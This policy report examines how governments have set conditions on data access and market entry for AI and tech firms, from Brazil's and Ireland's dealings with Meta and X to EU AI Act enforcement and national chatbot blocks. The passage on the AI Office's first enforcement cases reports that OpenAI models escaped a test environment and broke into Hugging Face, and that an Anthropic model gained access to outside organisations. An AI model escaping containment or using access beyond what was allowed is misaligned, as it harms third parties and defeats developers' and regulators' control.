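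Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a small American photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. A foreign government that wanted Google to discard its best model would face much stronger resistance, and might not be able to tell whether Google had complied.

So the terms have to preserve control from the start. A licence could cover one model for a fixed period, so the developer would need permission again before training the next. Factories could release their records in stages, as long as the developer keeps its promises. They could also keep a complete copy in a standard format, which would make it cheaper to change suppliers. None of this recovers what a model has already learned, but it gives the developer a reason to keep behaving well.

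The factory could also let a model consult the data without training on it. The model would look up a maintenance record when a task requires one, and the factory could end the arrangement by closing the connection. The contract must also stop the developer from keeping what the model retrieves, and the factory needs some way to check.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) favours federated training. Each factory trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which a central system combines. Competing manufacturers can then improve a shared model without showing each other their raw data. But the changes contain what the model learned from that data, so the manufacturers still give away much of the data's value if an American developer owns the combined model. They would keep more control if they owned the combined model themselves.

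Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should pool their strengths in industrial AI, beginning with hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price. Governments could promise to buy the products, which would bring in revenue and more operating data. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and factories. The aim of pooling is to keep a choice of suppliers, which would also make a threat to refuse one of them more credible.

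Access to factory data gives other countries less leverage over Chinese developers, who have plenty of factories at home to learn from. China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. American developers probably can't count on access to Chinese factories, which should make European and Japanese data more valuable to them than to their Chinese competitors.

Owning the data and the model still leaves some dependence on foreign technology. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026) reports that Germany opened an industrial AI data centre in Munich in February 2026 to reduce its reliance on American computing providers. *The AI Storm* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CSDS, recommends the same approach for Europe as a whole, which is to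 put industrial strengths first while continuing to invest in the rest of the technology.

A developer can also avoid a government's terms for access to data by buying the company that owns the data. Leicht generally favors partnerships with American firms, but he wants governments to screen such purchases. He gives the example of Jeff Bezos's startup Prometheus buying German manufacturers. An owner might accept a few billion dollars for a factory that seems worth a few hundred million, and the government would then have to negotiate with the new owner over records that were German-owned a year earlier.

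## Governments that put conditions on data

Governments or public bodies in Brazil, Ireland, South Korea and the United Kingdom have had to decide on what terms large technology companies could use data about their countries' people or territory. The Brazilian and Irish cases concerned Meta and X, which wanted to train AI models on social media posts. The other two cases did not concern AI training. Google wanted detailed maps of South Korea, and DeepMind, a British AI company that Google owns, received hospital records in the United Kingdom.

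### How data protection law controls AI training

Brazil, Ireland and the UK all relied on data protection law. In the EU, the GDPR lets a company use personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, only if it has a legal basis. Public posts count as personal data. A developer that wants to train on them can realistically either ask everyone for consent, a request most people will probably ignore, or rely on "legitimate interests". This second basis lets it train without asking if it has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue it, and does not override people's rights. People can then object, so regulators spend much of their time on whether users know about the training and how easily they can opt out.

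The IDPC's *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, describes two more rules that can restrict training on users' posts. A company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and people shared their posts to socialise. The company may also use only the data it needs, which is hard to reconcile with taking all public content. The regulator told users to object before Meta began training at the end of May 2025 if they wanted to keep their past posts out of the model.

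A European regulator can order a company to stop using data and fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, that would be about $6.6 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, using the model could be unlawful too, unless the developer had properly anonymised it. A regulator could therefore restrict sales of a model because of a breach in training, but this has not happened to Meta or X in the cases below.

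### Brazil and Meta

On 22 May 2024, Meta announced on its Brazilian blog that it might use public posts, photos and captions for its generative AI (The Brazilian Report, 2024). The new policy took effect on 26 June. Brazil had 102 million active Facebook users.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, opened an inspection on its own initiative. On 2 July it ordered Meta to suspend the training, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) for each day Meta did not comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains the ANPD's reasons. Public posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law does not accept legitimate interests as a basis for using such sensitive data. Even when the data was not sensitive, people who had posted for friends and family years earlier could not have expected Meta to train AI on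 it. Meta had notified EU users by email and in its apps but had not notified Brazilians, who needed eight steps to reach the opt-out form. It also had not explained how the training was in the best interests of children, as the law requires.

Meta asked the authority to reconsider. The authority refused on 10 July because Meta had promised safeguards without giving dates for them. NDTV reported that Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil during the talks, so Brazilians gained protection but temporarily lost access to those tools.

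The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August, 59 days after imposing it. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before training began, and to give users and non-users an easier way to opt out. It also agreed to pseudonymise the data during pre-training, by replacing names and other identifiers, and to guard against anyone working out who the people were. The authority kept its ban on training with data from people under 18.

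The fine was too small to explain why Meta complied. A year of defiance would have cost about $3.2 million, when Meta's revenue was about $450 million a day. Meta presumably cared more about its relations with the authorities in a very large market, and about the lawsuits and further orders that defiance might bring.

Events in Europe also helped the Brazilians. The consumer group Idec (2024) cited Meta's pause in the EU when calling for action in June, and the authority said Brazilians had worse notices and opt-outs than Europeans. This is some evidence that a concession to one government makes the next more likely to ask for it. But Brazil asked mostly for better notices, which required little of Meta.

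It is harder to tell how much protection Brazilians got. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the authority didn't establish whether Meta had trained on their posts before the suspension, or what would happen to that data. The authority also didn't publish details of how Meta would keep minors' data out of training. It left the main legal question, whether legitimate interests can justify AI training at all, to the inspection that continued after it lifted the suspension.

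Ronaldo Lemos, of a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, told Fortune (2024) that the decision would "very likely" encourage other companies to be less open about the data they use. The authority could act quickly because Meta had announced its plans. It would have had much more trouble with a developer that scraped Brazilian websites without telling anyone.

Brazil's data protection authority got Meta to pseudonymise training data and exclude minors' data, but only for data from Brazil. None of the measures the authority described concerned how Meta tests its models or decides whether to release them.

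### Ireland, Meta and X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads GDPR enforcement against Meta because the company's EU headquarters is in Ireland. Meta told the commission in March 2024 that it planned to train AI on public content from adults on Facebook and Instagram, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The plan covered Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the EU, where each service had more than 250 million monthly users.

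The regulator raised concerns, and in June Meta agreed to pause. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model* reports that the regulator welcomed the decision on 14 June, twelve days before users' deadline for opting out. The regulator secured the pause without a formal order or a fine, although it had the power to seek both. It then asked the European Data Protection Board for a common interpretation of the law, so that Meta would not face a different answer in every member state. Meta submitted a revised plan after the board replied in December, and started training on 27 May 2025.

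Meta made seven groups of changes, according to the regulator. Five concerned notices, objection forms and privacy settings. For example, Meta gave users longer notice, made the form easier to use and made it work inside the apps. The sixth updated Meta's risk assessments and other legal documents. Only the seventh directly affected the data and the model. Meta updated its measures for de-identifying posts and for filtering the training data and the model's output. The regulator didn't explain how strict these filters were or whether Meta also used them for posts from elsewhere.

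The pause lasted more than eleven months and delayed Meta's chatbot in Europe. Meta launched the chatbot in the United States in September 2023 (Kroet, 2025), but Europeans began to get it only in March 2025. Meta still released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, before it resumed training on European posts, so it could evidently build a new generation of models without those posts. This is consistent with scaling laws, which suggest that any one region's public text has low value for training.

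The regulator did not formally approve the new plan. Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, read its statement as implying no objection to Meta's reliance on legitimate interests. Hamburg's regulator took separate steps against the plan. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop it, but the court refused on 23 May. Meta therefore got the data, while Europeans kept better notices and a right to object. The Irish regulator required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

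In August 2024, the Irish regulator took X to court over the use of European posts to train Grok, a chatbot from X's sister company xAI. X had roughly 100 million monthly users in the EU and had already started using the posts. The regulator used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the High Court for an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of data.

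On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of personal data it had collected from public posts between 7 May and 1 August. It made this commitment permanent on 4 September, and the court closed the case without a fine. X therefore gave up less than three months of European posts and kept Grok. In April 2025 the regulator opened a wider inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' public posts. This inquiry could be much more serious than the 2024 case because it can lead to a fine.

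The two cases support Lemos's worry. Meta told the regulator about its plans, waited almost a year and changed its forms. X started training before it had satisfied the regulator, and its permanent commitment covered only the data from those months. A government that wants companies to consult it first has to leave those that do better off than those that start without permission.

The Irish regulator says its work on AI training also led other companies to add safeguards before launching in the EU. If so, public disputes alone understate its influence, although it has an interest in saying this. The changes it obtained from Meta and X were regional. X excluded some posts from training and Meta promised better filtering, but neither company agreed to let outsiders test its models.

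### South Korea and Google's maps

South Korea requires official approval to export maps at a scale of 1:25,000 or more detailed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google to Remove South Korean Defense Coordinates from Maps*. Google wanted to export the country's 1:5,000 map data, on which one centimetre represents 50 metres, because it needed the data on its servers abroad to offer full driving and walking directions. The committee that decides on exports includes the defence ministry and the intelligence service. It rejected Google's requests in 2007 and 2016 because North Korea might use the maps to find military sites.

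Google applied again in February 2025. The government wanted it to blur sensitive sites, remove geographic coordinates for Korean territory and build a data centre in South Korea. By September 2025 Google had agreed to the first two demands but would not commit to the data centre. The Asia Business Daily's *High-Precision Map Export Approved Under US Trade Pressure* explains that a data centre would have required Google to pay Korean corporate taxes.

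On 27 February 2026 the committee approved the export without the data centre. The Investor's *Approval mandates removal of coordinates and domestic processing, easing US tariff tension* describes the terms. A local partner must process the raw data on servers in South Korea. The government then reviews it, and only base maps and transport networks without contour lines may leave the country. Google must also station a map officer in South Korea and set up a "red button" for responding to security emergencies. The government can suspend or revoke the permit, though no fine was at stake.

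South Korea's government announced on 13 November 2026 that Google had met the security requirements. The Korea Times' *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (2026) reports that Google removed Korean coordinates from Google Maps and Google Earth and built a control system that blocks app updates that might expose the coordinates again. Google still has to delete Street View images of military and security sites. It is expected to start using the processed map data in 2027 at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea says Google has removed Korean coordinates from maps* (2026).

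This changes the product everywhere, although it affects only how Google shows South Korea. A version just for users there would have been useless, since the government was worried about people looking at the maps from abroad. Google also had to change how it releases app updates. The check on updates is narrow and has nothing to do with AI, but a government could use a similar condition to make a developer run a safety test before each model update.

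The case is weaker evidence of South Korea's bargaining power than the list of conditions suggests. Google managed without the data for 19 years and preferred this to building a data centre, even though it presumably lost some business as a result. In October 2026 it had 10.5 million monthly map users in the country, compared with 31.2 million for the local company Naver.

The United States also pushed South Korea to approve the export. Its trade office had complained about the restrictions for years, and The Investor reports that Washington tied the withdrawal of a threatened 25 per cent tariff to progress on such barriers. South Korea dropped the expensive condition that Google had not accepted but kept the security conditions, which Google had mostly accepted. Some Koreans thought their country was getting too little in return, including an official at a mapping company who complained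 that South Korea spends 150 billion won a year on precision maps and was giving them to Google for free.

It is too early to say whether the changes will last. Revoking the permit would not erase copies that Google had already exported. But Google will need new data as roads and buildings change, so the government will probably keep some influence after the first transfer. Apple has applied to export the same maps, and the outcome will show whether Google's terms become the standard.

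### The Royal Free and DeepMind

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that manages a London hospital, signed an agreement for DeepMind to process about 1.6 million partial patient records. Inside Privacy reports that these contained identifiable information about people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind used the records to test Streams, an app that warned doctors about acute kidney injury. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and did not use machine learning, so DeepMind was not training AI on the records.

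Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. One reason, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), was that the trust hadn't adequately told patients about the use of their data in the test. The ICO ruled against the trust because it was legally responsible for deciding how to use the records, while DeepMind processed them on its behalf.

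The ICO asked the trust to establish a legal basis for the project and for future trials, explain how it would respect patients' confidentiality, assess the effects on privacy, and commission an audit. It didn't impose a fine. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the law at the time allowed one only if a breach was likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and the firm doubted that this breach qualified. The trust accepted the terms, and Streams could keep using the data.

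DeepMind created its most unusual piece of governance itself. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, wrote that the company launched its health division in February 2016 with a panel of independent reviewers to scrutinise its work. The panel began 17 months before the ICO's ruling, though some news reports later described it as a result of the ICO's case. The panel's nine members included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet* and a former member of parliament.

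The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) covered security, clinical results, patient involvement and the division's legal position in its first annual report. According to TechCrunch, the panel found no sign that DeepMind Health was sharing its data with Google, but warned that the public might fear it would. Of all these cases, this review comes closest to a change in how a developer works. A company that depends on hospitals for data has a reason to accept this kind of scrutiny, because it needs hospitals and patients to trust it.

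DeepMind Health's review panel lasted less than three years. In November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the company then wound up the panel. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* quotes the company's explanation that the panel suited DeepMind Health "as a UK entity" and the division was now becoming part of something global. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reports that members had questioned how much information they could see and how much force their recommendations had.

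The hospital's obligations remained in force after the move. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reports that the ICO expected the measures from its audit to stay in place. The regulator was still publishing updates on the trust's compliance in July 2019. Its modest demands therefore outlasted a more ambitious arrangement that the company could end at any time. Google announced in 2021 that it would shut Streams down.

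### Notices, storage and model development

Critics of data conditions could say that they change notices, opt-outs and storage more often than they change how companies develop models. The cases mostly support this:

| Case | Notices and opt-outs | Storage and handling | Model development | Level of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Meta | 30 days' notice, easier opt-out | Protection against re-identification | Pseudonymised training data, no data from minors | One country |
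| Ireland and Meta | Notices, objection forms | Updated risk assessments | De-identified and filtered training data, output filters | One region |
| Ireland and X | None in the 2024 commitment | None | Under three months of posts excluded | One region |
| South Korea and Google | None | Local processing, limits on export | None | Product everywhere, for Korean locations |
| UK and the Royal Free | Steps by the hospital to inform patients | Privacy assessment and audit | None | The hospital only |

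Notices or storage changed in four of the five cases, and model development changed in three. Those three were the only cases that involved AI training, so regulators changed something about training every time they acted on it. Each time, they changed what went into the model but not how the company evaluated it, protected it from theft or decided whether to release it. These changes therefore matter more to the people who wrote the posts than to anyone worried about dangerous models.

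Five cases are too few to support a general rule, and all of them became public disputes. Quiet agreements between regulators and developers might look different.

The pattern is weaker evidence about governments' bargaining power than it first appears, because the regulators never asked for more testing. Data protection law gives people rights over information about themselves, and a developer could respect all of those rights and still release a model that helps people make weapons. Even Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, which temporarily took the product off the market there, was about personal data and children's access. The South Korean data centre case is the only clear example here of a company resisting an expensive demand until the government dropped it.

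A government that wants better testing in return for data would therefore need a different law or a contract. The Royal Free could have tried a contract in 2015. It had records that DeepMind couldn't find on the web, and it could have asked for a review panel that DeepMind could close only with the hospital's consent. DeepMind might have gone to another hospital, and it did later sign agreements with other NHS trusts. DeepMind would have found the demand much harder to avoid if the NHS had made it a condition at every hospital in the country.

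## Conditions on selling AI in a country

A government can require more testing as a condition of selling AI in its country, although Brazil and Ireland never asked Meta for this. The European Union has gone furthest with such requirements in its AI Act. Other governments have blocked a chatbot until the company changed something.

### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the Brussels Effect its name. Her theory, which Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, and *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* both summarise, has five conditions:

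1. The market is large, so companies would rather comply than leave.
2. The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. The rules are strict. A product that meets the world's strictest rules will usually be legal everywhere else, while lax rules leave nothing to spread.
4. The rules apply to something that can't move away, usually customers. A company can move its head office from Dublin to Singapore, but it can't take its Irish customers along.
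5. The product is costly to split into one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

A company follows EU rules inside the EU because the market is large, the regulator is capable and customers don't move elsewhere. It follows those rules in other countries only if making a separate version for the EU is also expensive, as in the earlier Anthropic example.

Most big technology companies can't easily ignore the European market. Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), by Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, puts the EU's share of the world's service imports at about 30 per cent. Meta gets 22 per cent of its revenue from Europe and Apple 24 per cent. Meyers adds that digital companies can't divert their sales to other markets as manufacturers can. A carmaker that leaves Europe can ship its cars to Brazil, but a social network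 that leaves loses its European users. This is less true of a frontier AI developer that is short of computing power, because it could use the capacity freed by leaving Europe to serve customers elsewhere.

The Brussels Effect has two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules outside the EU because following one standard is simpler, as when websites ask visitors from every country for consent to cookies. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own law, as Brazil did with parts of the GDPR in 2020. The de facto form can lead to the de jure form, because a company that already follows EU rules everywhere has a reason to lobby other governments against conflicting ones. The de jure form is more durable because a second government can enforce its own law, whereas a company can drop a voluntary practice.

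### Two forecasts for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected both forms for parts of the Act, which was then still a proposal. They thought companies were most likely to follow the EU rules worldwide for some of the systems the Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. The whole high-risk category covered an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They reasoned that if a rule affects a choice engineers make early in development, a company that complies only in the EU has to split the product at that point and maintain two sets of technology from then on, which they call "early forking". They expected less effect on credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The proposal had no specific rules yet for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies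 build on. Siegmann and Anderljung thought developers might still make these models fit EU rules, so that their customers' products would comply by default.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, by Alex Engler, forecast a more limited effect. Engler argued that LinkedIn would struggle to separate a European model from the rest because its recommendations draw on a network of users across borders. A firm that makes software for screening job applications already builds many separate models for different job openings, and possibly for different regions, so it can do the extra testing and paperwork only for those used in the EU. Engler expected manufacturers of cars and medical equipment containing AI to keep one production process, but he thought foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards. He also expected websites everywhere to tell visitors when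 they were talking to a chatbot, because adding one line of text is easy.

The two forecasts are more similar than they seem because both depend on how much it costs to make separate versions of a product for different regions. A company could easily show Engler's chatbot notice only to Europeans, but companies would show it to everyone because doing so costs almost nothing. Very cheap changes may therefore spread beyond Europe, and so may changes that are hard to confine to one region. Changes that are expensive but easy to confine will probably stay in Europe, and a lot of safety work could fall into that group.

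Nobody can test the forecasts for high-risk systems yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), most high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models matter most for frontier developers, and the delay does not affect them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

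### What the EU asks of frontier developers

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and European rules, gives the threshold for this group as 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) used in training. About eighteen models that Epoch AI tracked had passed it by May 2026. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

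These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the detail. For example, its safety chapter gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It also requires outside evaluators to test a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The Act lets developers do all the evaluation themselves, and companies complained that the Code went further than the law.

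*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed in full, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, aren't on the list either.

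A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. It also loses the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes. The signatures are therefore evidence that most American frontier developers would rather follow the Code than argue with the Commission case by case, but not that any of them changed how they test models. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study which found that the developers' own safety frameworks already matched much of the Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code came out, twenty companies had promised to publish such frameworks.

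### Looking for the effect outside Europe

The best-known figure in favour of a Brussels Effect comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cite the EU AI Act in their governance disclosures, 47 per cent have headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*).

Only 13 per cent of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those cited the Act. That leaves roughly 100 non-EU companies, or about 3 per cent of the sample. Many of them may simply be obeying the law in a market where they sell, because the Act covers foreign companies whose AI people use in the EU. Hajdari's article explains this, although it opens by claiming that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. The foundation also counted what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they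 do. Across the whole sample, only 12.4 per cent had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

Governments outside the EU haven't copied its AI Act much. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found similar bills only in Canada and Brazil, and both had stalled when it was written. Peru has passed two laws that echo the Act, and Norway is adopting the Act itself because of its close ties to the EU. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 that borrowed the EU's language about risk but left out compulsory outside audits. Its highest fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), compared with 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue under the EU's Act.

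American states have come closer to the EU's rules. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* describes a "striking resemblance" between the Act's transparency rules and those that took effect in California in January 2026, and calls this the return of the Brussels Effect. California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models that, like the EU's Code, require developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce risks.

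CSIS doubts that the EU caused this, because President Biden's 2023 executive order had already set a computing threshold that influenced both the EU's negotiators and the American states. The same people also worked on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a California safety bill and then led the Code's working group on reducing technical risks. CSIS concludes that the rules developed together. This explanation is better than one based on resemblance alone, because it identifies the people and documents that spread the ideas. Some European influence is still possible, since the Code was public while American legislators were finishing their bills.

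Outside testing would be a better place to look for an effect of the EU's Code, because the Code kept that requirement while California and New York removed it from their bills. If signatories began to commission outside tests for every major model, the Code might well be the reason. That would be hard to establish, however, because five American developers have also agreed to let a US government centre test their models before release, and Illinois has approved a law that requires outside evaluation.

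### The first enforcement cases

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and have a model taken off the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion, roughly the yearly cost of leaving the EU in the earlier example. A fine that size would give Anthropic a strong reason to comply or leave if it expected the Commission to impose one.

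Whether it expects that depends partly on the AI Office's staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 employees in July, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees. The 72 people in those two teams might be enough to supervise a handful of frontier developers closely, but they also have other work. Member states are further behind. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission who their main contact for enforcing the Act would be.

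The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their systemic risk duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

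The AI Office then turned to two incidents from the summer. During tests, OpenAI's models had escaped their environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office asked for more information because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), by November the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

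Bloomberg reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027 (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. As of early December, it had not fined a developer under these rules or ordered one to change a model.

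However, the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that this leaves doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape a test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the law applies that broadly.

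The Commission has a reasonable argument. A developer that sells a frontier model in the EU has to assess and reduce its risks, and it can hardly do that well if it can't contain the model during tests. The argument is weaker for a model the developer never sells in Europe. If the exemption is upheld, the EU can regulate the finished product but has little control over how a developer runs its experiments, and those experiments caused the harm. The dispute is therefore the most important test so far of whether a condition on selling AI can change how a company develops it.

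The Commission also has to weigh American threats of retaliation over its digital rules. A group of researchers and campaigners has urged it to go ahead anyway. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those reports.

### Products held back from Europe

Companies have sometimes responded to EU rules by launching products there late. In 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator objected that Google had not given it enough information. Google launched Bard there in July, almost four months after its launch in the United States and Britain, with more privacy information and controls. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after launching it elsewhere, because the Digital Markets Act, which aims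 to make large platforms compete more fairly, limits how Meta can combine data from different services.

In June 2024, Apple cited the same law for holding back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in Europe. It argued that the law might force it to open its devices to competitors in ways that put users' privacy and security at risk. The Commission replied that Apple was welcome to launch in Europe if it followed the rules. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the delay as an admission that the features would restrict competition. The features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American launch. Regulation probably explains only part of the delay, since Apple had released the features in American English first and added other languages gradually.

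Meta went further with models that can interpret images. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release them in the EU, and blamed the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. It then added a clause to the models' licences that withheld the licensed rights from people and companies based in the EU. This was an easy way to leave a market, but an incomplete one, because the models were open-weight and anyone who ignored the licence could find a copy.

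Most of these products arrived within a year, which suggests the companies wanted European customers but could wait for them. Κωστάκη (2026) reports in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* that Meta has told the Commission it will soon bring its AI agent Muse to the EU too. Bertuzzi and Miller (2026) also think, in *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory ‘sandwich’*, that Europe is too large and profitable for AI companies to do without.

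Data protection rules delayed Meta's image models and Bard, while competition rules delayed Apple Intelligence and Threads. None of these delays was caused by a safety test, so they are weak evidence of how developers would react if the EU required more testing. They do suggest that a delay can hurt the government too. Meyers points out that few Europeans missed Threads, but that going without a tool that makes workers much more productive would do real economic damage.

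Companies also make versions just for Europe. Meyers cites Meta's paid subscriptions without targeted advertising and Microsoft's edition of Windows without its own media player. He thinks companies are more likely to confine a change to Europe if it annoys customers, because refusing everyone else a change that customers like makes a company look bad. Most customers would not notice an extra safety test, so companies would face little pressure to extend it elsewhere unless something went wrong.

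### Four national blocks

Some governments have blocked a chatbot and then negotiated with the company behind it. These cases are easier to interpret than the AI Act because the government made a demand, the company lost access, and the block ended when the government was satisfied.

| Block | Length | Main demand | What changed | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | 28 days | Privacy notices, a right to object, age checks | All three, in a basic form | Age checks in Italy, objection form in Europe, notice for everyone |
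| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | 72 days, new app downloads only | Compliance with privacy law | Korean privacy terms, an opt-out from training, an end to some data transfers | Mostly South Korea |
| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | 22 days | An end to sexual images of real people without consent | Limits on editing and generating images | Partly worldwide, partly by country |
| Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | 12 days | The same | The same | The same |

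Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about this, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The Garante published conditions in April, and OpenAI restored the service on the 28th after meeting most of them. OpenAI published a notice about training for people in Europe and elsewhere, and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. OpenAI agreed to work on a stronger age check later.

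A single order led OpenAI to make changes at three geographic scales. The notice was the cheapest to extend, since it costs the same for one country as for the world, and it reached furthest. An objection form costs more as more people use it, and OpenAI offered it where the GDPR gave people the right to object.

OpenAI had little Italian revenue to lose. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, OpenAI complained that this was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. Its stronger reasons to cooperate were that it expected to grow and that every other EU country had the same data protection law. Two weeks after the Italian order, Europe's data protection regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. Italy's threat worked partly because other EU countries could take similar action under the same law.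 A country enforcing a law of its own would not have that advantage.

A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. OpenAI had made its changes long before, so the block had more effect than the fine.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the developers were sensitive to the ban but not very vulnerable to it. So a block loses some of its force within days if users can evade it.

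South Korea's block was milder. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, stopped new downloads of its app there on 15 February 2025, after the country's privacy commission recommended it. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their requests, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek stopped sending the requests to the Chinese company that had received them, let users opt out of having their text used for training, and wrote Korean privacy terms. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The commission couldn't stop people from downloading the models and running them on their own, but a copy on a Korean company's own server doesn't send data to China.

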